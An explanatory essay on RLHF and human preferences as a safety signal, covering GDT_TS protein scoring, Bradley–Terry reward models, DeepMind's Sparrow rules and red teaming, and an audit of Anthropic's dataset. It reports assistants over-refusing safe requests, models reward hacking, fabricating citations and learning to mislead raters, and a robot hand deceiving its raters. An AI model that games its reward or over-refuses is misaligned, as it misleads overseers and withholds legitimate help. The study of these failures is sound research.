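# Human preference feedback as a safety signal for questions with no agreed definition of success

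## Checkable tasks, open-ended questions, and how preferences become a training signal

Developers of conversational AI assistants train and judge their systems largely on which replies people prefer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Developers also use these choices as a safety signal, meaning any measurement that helps them tell harmful from harmless behaviour in training or evaluation. They rely on preferences this much because nobody can write a complete test of a good answer for most of what users ask.

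Geoffrey Irving, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, described the problem to VentureBeat in 2022, just after his team presented a research chatbot named Sparrow. He compared Sparrow with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold has "a rigorous notion of what the answer is", since a laboratory can measure the folded protein and check the predicted shape. In conversation, Irving said, "you're dealing with mushy questions and humans", and "there will be no full definition of success".

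A task is checkable if someone can score its output against a known answer or with a test that does not depend on anyone's opinion. A question is open-ended if no complete test of a good answer exists. Irving's contrast holds up well, but the protein side is more complicated than an interview remark can convey.

### Scoring a predicted protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of what the protein does depends on that shape. Laboratories measure shapes with X-ray crystallography, cryo-electron microscopy or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). AlphaFold computes a shape from the amino acid sequence alone. According to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had determined over fifty years, so known answers were available for both training and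 testing. By July 2026 Google had broken up the AlphaFold team and moved some of its members to projects around Gemini, its general-purpose model, whose users ask many of the questions that Irving called mushy.

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has tested methods for predicting protein structure every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories that have determined a structure tell the organisers before they publish it. The organisers release only the amino-acid sequence, research groups send in predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the measured ones. Because the test depends on secrecy, CASP asks laboratories to hold back papers, preprints and conference talks until the modelling phase ends. Its rules also bar assessors from competing in the part of the contest they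 judge. In the 2024 round, 110 research groups submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

The best-known score is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one and looks for the fit that brings as many amino acids as possible to within a set distance of their measured positions. (Each amino acid in the chain counts as one "residue", and the position of one particular carbon atom stands for the position of the whole residue.) The program does this for four distances: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, an ångström being a ten-millionth of a millimetre. CASP's *Results Table HELP* gives the formula:

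GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Here P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström, P2 the percentage within 2, and so on. If a prediction places 70% of residues within 1 ångström, 85% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, the sum is 350 and the score is 87.5. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the prediction.

The median score of the closest prediction for each target passed 90 when AlphaFold2 arrived in 2020 and has hardly changed since. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think it cannot rise much further for most single proteins, because the predictions already agree with the measurements about as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. The most recent CASP round ended with a conference in Rome in November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, 毛 and 杨 (2026) cite the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin as saying that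 its joint team with Nankai University took first place in single-protein prediction and several other categories. The center is describing its own team's win, but readers can check the claim because CASP publishes the predictions and their scores on its website.

### What the protein test cannot settle

The measured structure is also an estimate, because proteins flex and a structure file records a snapshot or an average of a moving molecule. Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*, estimated how much this movement affects the score. For each target, they scored the same prediction against a set of plausible shapes and measured the spread. The standard deviation reached 0.3 points for X-ray structures and 1.23 points for NMR structures, so a half-point lead on an NMR target means very little. Software also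 adds some noise. The developers of OpenStructure, a software package for structural biology, computed GDT_TS for the predictions of the 2022 round with a simpler program than the official one. According to OpenStructure's *GDT*, 96.5% of the differences were within 2 points and the largest was 7.39.

Sometimes a prediction is good enough to correct the measured structure it is scored against. In the 2024 round, the assessor for cryo-electron microscopy checked predicted and measured structures against the underlying experimental maps, and for three targets could suggest improvements to the measured structure.

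A harder problem is that GDT_TS assumes one right shape. Many proteins have several working shapes, and some stretches of protein never settle into any. CASP now tests RNA as well. Laboratories had observed two shapes for one piece of HIV RNA, and the closest prediction fell between them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues leave open whether that prediction was wrong or the molecule passes through a range of shapes that includes it. In another task, groups predicted the spread of shapes of a short flexible linker in a bacterial protein, and assessors compared the predictions with two kinds of laboratory data. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both, and those that best fitted one kind did not rank highly on the other.

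Someone then has to decide how accurate a prediction must be to count as a success. For the position of a small drug-like molecule on a protein, computational researchers accept an error of up to 2.5 ångströms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this would satisfy a chemist choosing which compound to make next, and think 1 ångström is more realistic. Roughly half of the predictions from AlphaFold3, the successor system, meet that standard. CASP's main score also depends on the choice of cutoffs. A stricter version, GDT_HA, uses 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If 40% of the residues in the example above lie within half an ångström, the same prediction scores 72.5 on GDT_HA instead of 87.5 on the main score.

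People have also done some of the judging by eye. In the seventh round of the contest, according to *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, assessors found GDT_TS useful for shortlisting predictions made without a known related structure, but had to look at the models to rank them.

Protein predictions can still be checked objectively. On an ordinary protein, a prediction that scores 90 is better than one that scores 60, whoever runs the program. But predictions become harder to check when the question shifts from where the atoms are to which shapes the molecule takes, or to whether a prediction is good enough to design a drug with.

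Conversation is even more open-ended. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, which introduced Sparrow, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) observe that many deployed systems work in settings with "no program that computes the system's objective", though developers can still specify *some* aspects of good behaviour in advance. They limited Sparrow to answering questions because it is easier to judge whether a reply provided the requested information than whether it was good chit-chat.

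### Why a question may lack a check

Suppose a user asks an assistant: "My mother is 79 and has fallen twice since the spring. She wants to stay in her own house. I could give up my job and move in with her, but my brother thinks she belongs in a care home. What should I do?" Four separate problems make it hard to score the assistant's reply, and they have different remedies.

Some claims in a reply are true or false but hard to check. The assistant might tell the user that she would qualify for a carer's allowance, or that one of her mother's tablets is known to cause dizziness. A benefits adviser and a pharmacist could settle these claims in an afternoon, but a rater (a person who judges a model's replies, whether paid worker, expert or user) has only a few minutes and can't consult them. More time may not be enough. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental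 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with as much time as they wanted. Sparrow displayed its evidence next to its claims to make checking easier, but Glaese and colleagues report that raters still often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether a claim was faithful to the evidence.

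Whether the advice was good depends largely on what happens afterwards. The mother may fall again in the care home, or the user may move in and be unable to find work two years later. By then, the rater has moved on and the developer has probably replaced the model. Even a developer who waited would see only the results of the family's choice, not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Raters also see little of how advice develops over a long exchange, since long conversations take a lot of effort to judge. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between including them and collecting feedback efficiently, and expect that it will make RLHF less effective in long conversations.

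Even if every fact were known, including future ones, the mother's safety would still conflict with her independence, and both would conflict with her daughter's income. No measurement can determine how many years of living at home are worth one broken hip. Goals for the reply itself can also conflict. Glaese and colleagues treat helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness as separate goals, and a reply can meet some but not others. One that says only "please talk to her doctor and a social worker" is correct and harmless, but it gives little help because the user could have thought of it herself. Casper and colleagues note that raters who must pick text that satisfies certain constraints can end up preferring such evasive replies.

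Finally, the user and her brother already disagree, and a group of raters would too. Some people think a daughter owes her mother this sacrifice, and others think no decent parent would accept it. The trade-off would trouble even a single adviser, but this difficulty arises between people, even if each of them has made up their mind. Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist whom VentureBeat asked about Sparrow, similarly said that what offends one person may not offend another.

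Money or better tools can reduce the cost of verification, and people can wait out at least some delays. CASP involves both obstacles, since each target takes laboratory work and the groups wait months for their scores, but it ends with a measurement that everyone agreed in advance to accept. When goods conflict or people differ, someone has to choose the weights, or choose whose weights count, before there is anything to check. A reply to the worried daughter faces all four obstacles. A rater who prefers reply A to reply B may be responding to any of them, and the record of the choice doesn't show which.

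### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF turns many such choices into a number that a computer can maximise. It starts with a language model that has learned to write fluently by predicting text. Developers have usually also trained this model on examples of good replies. Three steps follow, which developers often repeat with the improved model.

Preference feedback can come from comparisons, in which the model writes two or more replies to the same message and a rater says which is best. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), paid workers held conversations with the model and chose the more helpful of two replies at every turn. Other developers also collect preference feedback as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply.

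Next, developers train a reward model, whose job is to predict the raters' judgements. In OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, this is a language model without its final layer, the part that would pick the next word. It reads a message and a reply, and returns a single number, the reward. Raters never supply such numbers. They only say "A" or "B", so something has to connect rewards with choices, and the usual connection is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

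P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a predicted probability of one half of being preferred. As the gap between them grows, the predicted probability that the higher-reward reply is preferred approaches 1.

Suppose that 100 raters compare two replies to the daughter's message and 75 choose A. To match that share, the gap x in the formula must satisfy 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) = 0.75, so e^x = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 and x = ln 3, or about 1.10. Training finds this value by trial and correction. The penalty for each comparison is −ln of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1.10, the penalty is 0.29 for each rater who chose A and 1.39 for each who chose B, which averages 0.56. The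 average penalty would be 0.69 with a gap of zero and 0.80 with an overconfident gap of 3.

With this formula, the reward model predicts preferences that the raters may never have expressed. Suppose reply A scores 1.10 higher than B, and B scores 1.10 higher than a third reply, C. The gap between A and C is then 2.20, so the formula predicts that 90% of raters would choose A over C, even if no rater ever compared the two. The formula also does not record why the raters split 75 to 25 between A and B. The gap is ln 3 whether every rater found the choice close and leaned towards A, or three quarters were certain of A and the rest were equally certain of B.

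The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Left to run freely, this tends to go wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited set of replies and makes mistakes on unfamiliar ones, and, as *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains, training may lead the assistant to exploit those mistakes and produce nonsensical text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. What the algorithm maximises, averaged over the assistant's own replies, is:

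reward − β × (ln p_new − ln p_start)

Here p_new is the probability the assistant now gives the reply, p_start is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. InstructGPT's training applied the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the intuition that the starting model has a style worth staying close to.

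In the 75% case, the result depends heavily on β. If training reaches the exact optimum of this formula, a reward gap of ln 3 multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(ln 3 / β). With β = 1, the odds triple, so an assistant that used to write A and B equally often now writes A three times out of four, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 3^10, about 59,000, and the assistant almost never writes B. Real training never reaches the optimum exactly, but a weak penalty still pushes the assistant toward almost always writing A, even though a quarter of raters preferred B.

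The reward in the last step does not have to come from raters. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compare final answers and return 1 or 0, and for a coding task it can run a suite of tests. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes in this way. It removes the need to guess what raters would say, but it covers only what the check covers, and code that passes every test may still be insecure. Verifiable rewards and reward model scores are both proxy rewards, because the assistant trains on them as substitutes for the quality its developers want. How closely a proxy reward matches that quality depends on the task. No program can compute a verifiable reward for the daughter's message, so the developer has to rely on raters.

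### Why developers adopted preferences, and what safety adds

Christiano and colleagues popularised the modern form of RLHF in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), before it was applied to chatbots. In traditional reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward, as a video game supplies points. Christiano and colleagues assumed no such reward and instead had a human overseer compare two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and say which was better. The aim was for the agent to learn to behave as the overseer preferred while asking for as few comparisons as possible. This was an advance for designers who could recognise good behaviour but not define it. Casper and colleagues explain that people can convey a goal this way without writing it as a formula, and that judging behaviour is often easier than demonstrating it. Preferences also looked like a remedy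 for reward hacking (raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure), because the hand-written formulas they replaced were easy to exploit.

An assistant's developers also want to use the same preference judgements as a safety signal. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) lists inaccurate or invented information, discriminatory language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour among the possible failures in dialogue. A safety signal has to detect these even when they are rare and when the reply is otherwise pleasant to read.

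Comparisons are poorly suited to this because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the predictions the same. InstructGPT's developers had to fix the zero point by convention, and set it so that replies written by their own raters scored zero on average. Comparisons therefore show which of two replies is better, but not whether either is acceptable. Suppose both replies to the daughter tell her to stop her mother's blood-pressure tablets at once, one warmly and the other curtly. If 75% of raters prefer the warm one, the gap in reward is 1.10. The gap would be the same if 75% preferred the slightly better of two sound replies.

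The raters could notice the danger and say so if they were asked and knew enough about the tablets. Glaese and colleagues write that human supervision works only if the supervisors are well informed and motivated, and if the data collection can withstand their errors. The overseer in 2017 only had to see whether the behaviour on the screen looked right, but here the rater needs to know some pharmacology. A mistake would hurt the mother, who is not part of the conversation.

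Anthropic's developers addressed part of this problem by changing the question they asked workers. For helpfulness, workers chose the better reply. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, so that the comparisons would be directly about harm. These comparisons still don't draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable replies, but the workers are at least judging harm. The developers also had to combine two kinds of judgement into one reward. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that reward models' accuracy improved somewhat more consistently with model and dataset size when they were trained on helpfulness alone or harmlessness alone than when they were trained on a mixture of the two.

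## The case for asking people narrower questions

Anthropic's developers split "which reply is better?" into two questions, one about help and one about harm. Glaese and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind Sparrow, thought that harm was still too broad to ask about. They accepted that developers depend on human judgement where no program computes the objective, and tried to make that judgement more usable by asking narrower questions. A rater who hesitates over "is this harmful?" can often say at once whether a reply threatens someone or recommends an investment. The team also wanted to use specific questions to find where a model was failing, and to direct raters to look for failures they would not have thought of themselves.

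Proponents of narrower questions wrote rules for some of the ways a conversation can go wrong and left the rest to an ordinary preference judgement. They don't claim to have defined a good conversation.

### Twenty-three rules and two rating tasks

The team started from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and turned it into a chatbot by giving it a written example of good conversation. They then wrote 23 rules. Eighteen cover harmful or incorrect statements. For example, Sparrow must not threaten anyone, claim to have a body, endorse a conspiracy theory or offer medical advice. Four cover helpfulness, such as staying on topic. The team added the last, a catch-all against statements "that could be considered harmful", to compare a broad question with narrow ones.

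The team based the helpfulness rules on failures it saw in the chatbot's conversations. This didn't work for the harm rules, because the chatbot rarely produced harmful language unless someone provoked it. The team therefore drew the harm rules from published work on language harms, and consulted a legal expert on medical, legal and financial advice. Every rule had to be short and make sense on its own, since raters would switch rules from one conversation to the next.

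In the preference task, one of two they did, raters read an unfinished conversation and picked the best continuation, usually from four. They could also mark every option as bad, and the team then trained the preference model as if an imaginary reply with an average score had beaten them all. This partly makes up for the fact that comparisons alone don't separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

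In the other task, adversarial probing, a rater received one rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then judged on a five-point scale whether Sparrow had done so. The team collected 14,576 of these conversations. A preference rater comparing the warm and curt replies about the blood-pressure tablets may choose the warm one, but a rater shown the medical-advice rule should mark both as violations.

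### Two scores for one reply

Each task produced its own reward model. The preference model is a Bradley–Terry model. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow followed the rule, so a single model can handle all 23 rules.

The team used these scores first to choose among finished replies. Sparrow wrote eight candidates, four of them drawing on web search results, and the user saw the one with the highest combined score:

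score = sigmoid(r − r_avg) × (p1 × p2 × … × pn)^(1/n)

Here r is the candidate's preference reward, r_avg is the average preference reward, and p1 to pn are the estimated probabilities that the candidate follows each of the n rules. The second factor is the geometric mean of those probabilities.

In a formula like this, one low probability pulls down the whole product, but the root softens the effect so much that a rule-breaking reply can still win. An average reply that certainly follows all 23 rules scores 0.5. Suppose another reply has a preference reward 1.10 above average, and the rule model gives it a 1% chance of following one rule and a 100% chance of following the others. Its first factor is 0.75 and its second is 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82, so it scores 0.61 and wins. The compliant reply would win only if the estimated probability that the other reply follows that one rule fell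 below about 1 in 11,000.

The team also used both models in reinforcement learning. They averaged the rule scores, rescaled the preference and rule rewards to comparable ranges, and added them, with penalties for length and bad formatting. Here too, a reply can make up for breaking a rule if people like it enough. Developers who want a stricter balance can change it without new ratings, because the raters judged each rule separately. Glaese and colleagues consider this a key practical advantage of detailed rules.

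### How well it worked

When raters tried to make the finished system break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind reported a rate roughly three times as high for the original chatbot. The 8% covers the eighteen specific rules on harm and correctness but not the catch-all rule, so a reply that was dangerous in a way no specific rule mentions would not count. It also excludes conversations that raters were unsure about.

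Sparrow did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The team offer three guesses why. The first is that Sparrow could often find web pages that convincingly supported a medical answer or even a stereotype. The second is that they collected less data on some rules to protect raters from upsetting material. This fits the rules on insults, stereotypes and microaggressions, which have between 515 and 562 ratings each, against 4,302 for the rule on claiming feelings. It fits medical and legal advice less well, since those rules have over 1,000 ratings each, more than the rule on staying on topic. The third guess is that many preference raters had never done the rule task, and so "may unknowingly pick rule-breaking responses". If so, the preference data rewarded some of the behaviour that the rule data penalised.

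A separate experiment gives better evidence that preferences alone are a poor safety signal. The team trained several versions of the chatbot with different rewards and conversations, without search or the choice among eight candidates. Raters liked the replies of the version trained on preference rewards alone much more than the original chatbot's, but that version broke rules more often. Adding either adversarial conversations or the rule reward to the training lowered the violation rate. The version with both had the lowest rate, and raters still clearly preferred it to the original. The team do not establish why preference training increased violations. Their guess about unknowing raters concerns the five stubborn rules, but it would also fit here.

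None of this yet shows that narrow questions work better than one broad question about harm. To test that, the team collected 1,078 conversations with the original chatbot. In about half of them, raters tried to make it break one specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it break the catch-all rule. Other raters then judged every conversation against all the rules, with two people independently judging each rule.

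The team measured rater agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.37 on whether a conversation broke the catch-all rule and 0.53 on whether it broke any of the specific harm rules, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. If raters flag a fifth of all conversations, two people flagging at random would disagree on 32% of them. An alpha of 0.37 would then correspond to disagreement on about 20% of conversations, and 0.53 to about 15%.

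That gain is real but not large, and some of it may come from asking more questions rather than narrower ones. Each person judged at most five rules per conversation, so the verdict on "any specific rule" combines several people's answers, while each verdict on the catch-all is one person's answer to one question. Agreement also stayed low on subtle rules, such as the one on microaggressions. Sparrow's developers had to correct one another when they discussed a single reply.

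Narrower questions also helped the classifiers that learn from raters. The team used the same conversations to train a rule model of the kind described above and a general safety classifier that learned only to separate conversations with a violation from those without. They compared the two by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen violating conversation a higher violation score than a randomly chosen compliant one, where guessing gives 0.5. The rule model reached 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77. With half the training data the figures were 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. This matters when every extra example requires someone to read or provoke abuse. However, the test set held only about 160 conversations, and the two classifiers also differed in design, so the text of the rules may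 not explain the whole gap.

The clearest benefit of narrower questions is that they help find failures. Raters who targeted a specific rule were more likely to elicit a violation of it than raters trying to elicit harmful responses in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which raters given the general task seldom thought of, even though their instructions listed it.

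### "Supported" in place of "true"

DeepMind narrowed the question of truth in the same way. Its researchers say that Sparrow's answers are difficult to check even for experts, so they asked raters whether a reply was plausible and whether the web excerpt beside it supported it, rather than whether it was true. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters said yes to both questions 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version of the original chatbot that always searched.

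Sparrow gave evidence on 84% of the turns where raters thought it necessary. An estimated two thirds of all the turns that seemed to need evidence got a plausible reply with evidence that supported it.

The narrower question is easier to answer because people have less to judge. One user asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books. Sparrow replied that firemen burn them down, and displayed a supporting excerpt from a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

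Glaese and colleagues acknowledge that supported statements are not necessarily correct, and that they did not study whether the sources were trustworthy. The 78% is therefore not a measure of accuracy. They defend the standard as a conservative one that raters can apply. They also fact-checked a small sample of non-adversarial conversations themselves. They rated 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true and 63% "true", against 63% and 44% for the original chatbot without search. Displaying evidence does seem to have made the answers more accurate.

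### Anthropic's broad question, and an audit of the answers

Anthropic's developers made the opposite choice earlier in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that they did not try to define "helpful" or "harmless" and mostly let workers interpret the words as they saw fit. They reasoned that human feedback is most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and that turning those intuitions into rules may lose what made them worth collecting. They also hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

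Only roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data when the developers first selected workers to keep. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, workers and Anthropic researchers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Models trained on both kinds of data were much less harmful than models trained on helpfulness data alone, and they remained very helpful. But the developers also found that the two goals conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much *worse* than chance at predicting judgements about harm, and the reverse was also true. A model that had learned nothing about harm would score about 50%. To score well below that, it must systematically rate the more harmful reply higher, as it would if it had learned to reward compliance with any request, including one for help with a bank robbery.

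At one stage the conflict produced an assistant that recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The developers blamed the question they had given workers. Because they had asked for the more harmful reply, their data showed what to avoid but contained few good responses to dangerous requests, and the assistant could score well by refusing everything. They wanted what they called a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

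For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) later read about 4,200 of the conversations that the dataset marks as the harmless choice. In only 11.8% did the assistant properly decline or explain the problem. In 44.5% it was harmless because it had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. The prompts were also uneven. Some workers attacked the model with requests about violent crime, while one asked what it would write with alphabet soup. The dataset gives every comparison the same weight.

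They then trained three small language models on the data. These models refused between 44% and 63% of unsafe prompts, compared with under 2% for versions trained only on the helpfulness half. The models also refused between 16% and 34% of safe prompts, up from almost none. One of them refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Some identity terms, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the harmful half of the dataset, and the models may have learned to treat such words as warning signs.

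The audit has its own limits. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, and only one of them read each conversation. The models, chosen because they had no earlier safety training, were old and small by 2024 standards. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would also catch some confused replies.

Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that much of the supposed trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from crude objectives and poor data. They grant that some of it is real, since an assistant can't both explain how to kill someone and refuse to. But refusing a safe question because it names an ethnic group protects nobody. This seems right, and the Sparrow experiments also suggest it. Combining rule rewards with adversarial training reduced violations to their lowest level, and raters still preferred Sparrow's replies over the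 original chatbot's.

It is less clear that Anthropic's question needed to be narrower. The question was broad, but it also asked workers to compare two replies, and the 43.7% figure is mainly a result of that. A worker asked "is this reply harmful, yes or no?" could have rejected both replies without any list of rules. Sparrow's catch-all was a yes-or-no question of this kind, and raters agreed on it less than on the specific rules. So narrower questions probably help, but a broad yes-or-no question would have given Anthropic part of Sparrow's advantage.

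### What the rules leave out

A list of rules covers only the harms its writers thought of. Of 566 conversations in which raters attacked the catch-all, at least 19 contained a harm that no specific rule mentioned, though a member of the team examined only 36 conversations that the ratings had singled out. In five of the 19, the chatbot gave advice on killing or poisoning people, and in another it pretended to reveal the search history of the user's husband. Glaese and colleagues never claimed that their list was complete, and they keep the broad question as a way of discovering new rules. This is sensible, but it means that the narrow questions depend on the broad one to cover harms the rules miss.

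Even if the list were complete, raters would miss some harms that appear only across many conversations. For example, Sparrow could follow the rule against stereotypes every time and still hardly ever name a woman when users ask about notable scientists. Because no single reply breaks the rule, a rater who judges one conversation at a time has no violation to mark.

The team looked for such patterns with standard tests of bias. One set of questions describes people from different social groups and asks something that the description doesn't settle, so the right answer is "I don't know". On a scale where zero means no lean towards stereotypes, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, with increases in 10 of 11 categories. Much of the increase came from the trained chatbot answering more often when it should have said it didn't know. Accuracy on these questions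 fell from 87% to 65%, and the trained chatbot's mistakes tended to follow the stereotype. The scores are still low in absolute terms, but a training method with an explicit rule against stereotypes had made stereotyped answers more common, and none of the rule ratings could have revealed it. Glaese and colleagues report this themselves, and describe their methods as limited to harms that raters can detect in single examples without much help.

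For open-ended questions, the most important gap is that no rule covers whether the advice was good. The rules would stop Sparrow from telling the daughter to change her mother's tablets. Taken strictly, they would also stop it from advising her on her finances or offering an opinion, and it might have little left to say. When one user asked for a short rhyming poem about AI, Sparrow declined on the grounds that it wasn't human. Preference raters still have to judge the advice on whether she should give up her job, and they agreed with an alpha of only 0.44. For judging whether advice is good, the Sparrow team therefore had the same noisy signal as everyone else, though previous work suggests that training can extract a useful average from it.

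### What later developers kept

Much of this remained in use after the 2022 systems. Chehbouni and colleagues name Google DeepMind's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2 among the later models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also describe adversarial probing, now usually called red teaming, as a source of both safety tests and training data. Some developers still use specific questions, now in rubrics that serve as rewards, although a language model usually answers them rather than a person.

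## The case that approval stops tracking quality once models are trained on it

Random errors in preference ratings cancel out if developers collect enough ratings, so critics of preference training worry more about errors that consistently favor one kind of reply. If raters approve of confident replies slightly more than they should, their ratings may still be a decent guide to quality among replies that nobody wrote to please them. Training on those ratings makes them less reliable, because the assistant learns whatever earns approval, and sounding confident is often easier than being right.

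### Three rewards

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer. Experts with unlimited time could often establish it, but they cost too much to use throughout training. The human reward is what ordinary raters approve in the few minutes they have. The proxy reward, usually a reward model's score, is what the assistant trains on.

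Raters can approve of something other than what developers want. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave feedback on a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between them and the object, where it looked to them as if it was reaching for the object. A better reward model would not have helped, because the raters themselves approved of this behavior.

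The reward model can also imitate raters badly, often by giving high scores to replies that any reader would reject, such as nonsensical text. This usually does less harm because, as Wen and colleagues point out, people can refuse to use such replies once they recognise them. A reply that fools raters, however, may also fool the developers who spot-check the model.

For example, a rater who looks nothing up will approve equally of a reply that is properly sourced and one with invented references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that raters can tell the two apart only by checking, and that "checking is the expensive step that preference pipelines skip". Sparrow's developers handled part of that step by showing raters the supporting excerpt.

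### When choosing the best-liked reply does harm

Raters' mistakes don't always make selection harmful, and a simple model shows when they do. Let a reply's score be its quality plus its appeal, where appeal covers everything else that raters like, such as warmth, length or agreement. An assistant writes 16 replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score, much as Sparrow did with eight. If quality and appeal follow a joint normal distribution, the winning score lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The average change in quality, in standard deviations of quality, is then:

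change in quality = 1.77 × (1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

Here, s is the standard deviation of appeal divided by that of quality, and ρ is the correlation between appeal and quality. Everything after the multiplication sign is the correlation between quality and the score.

| Spread of appeal relative to quality (s) | Correlation of appeal with quality (ρ) | Change in quality | Change in appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
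| 1 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.79 | +3.16 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.22 | +3.07 |

(Both changes are in standard deviations of quality.)

In the first row, half of what raters respond to has nothing to do with quality, yet selection still raises quality a good deal. In the second row, appeal varies twice as much and accounts for most of the gain in approval, but quality still improves. Quality falls only in the last row, where the more appealing replies tend to be worse. In general, selection lowers quality when ρs is below −1. This can happen only if appeal varies more than quality does, and when s = 2 the correlation must be below −0.5.

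Many questions won't meet that condition. If the daughter asks how to apply for a carer's allowance, there is little reason to expect wrong instructions to be more appealing than right ones. But suppose she has half decided to give up her job and asks whether she should. The 16 replies may all be competent and differ little in quality but a lot in warmth, and the warmest may be the ones that praise her devotion without addressing what she will live on.

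The model explains how selecting on approval can do harm, but not how approval could be a good guide to quality at first and then stop being one. Choosing from a thousand replies instead of 16 makes every change in the table larger, but never turns a gain into a loss. In the last row, approval was already a bad guide before anyone selected on it.

### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, whose judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. When they optimised language models against a proxy model's score, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising.

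For the method of choosing the best of n replies, they found that a short formula fits the results:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty in RLHF.) The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the last term is β ln d instead of βd.

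They also worked out what would happen if the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Any gain in the proxy score would divide between the gold score and the noise in proportion to their variances, as in the first two rows of the table, and the gold score would never fall. It did fall, so the proxy's errors must have had some other structure.

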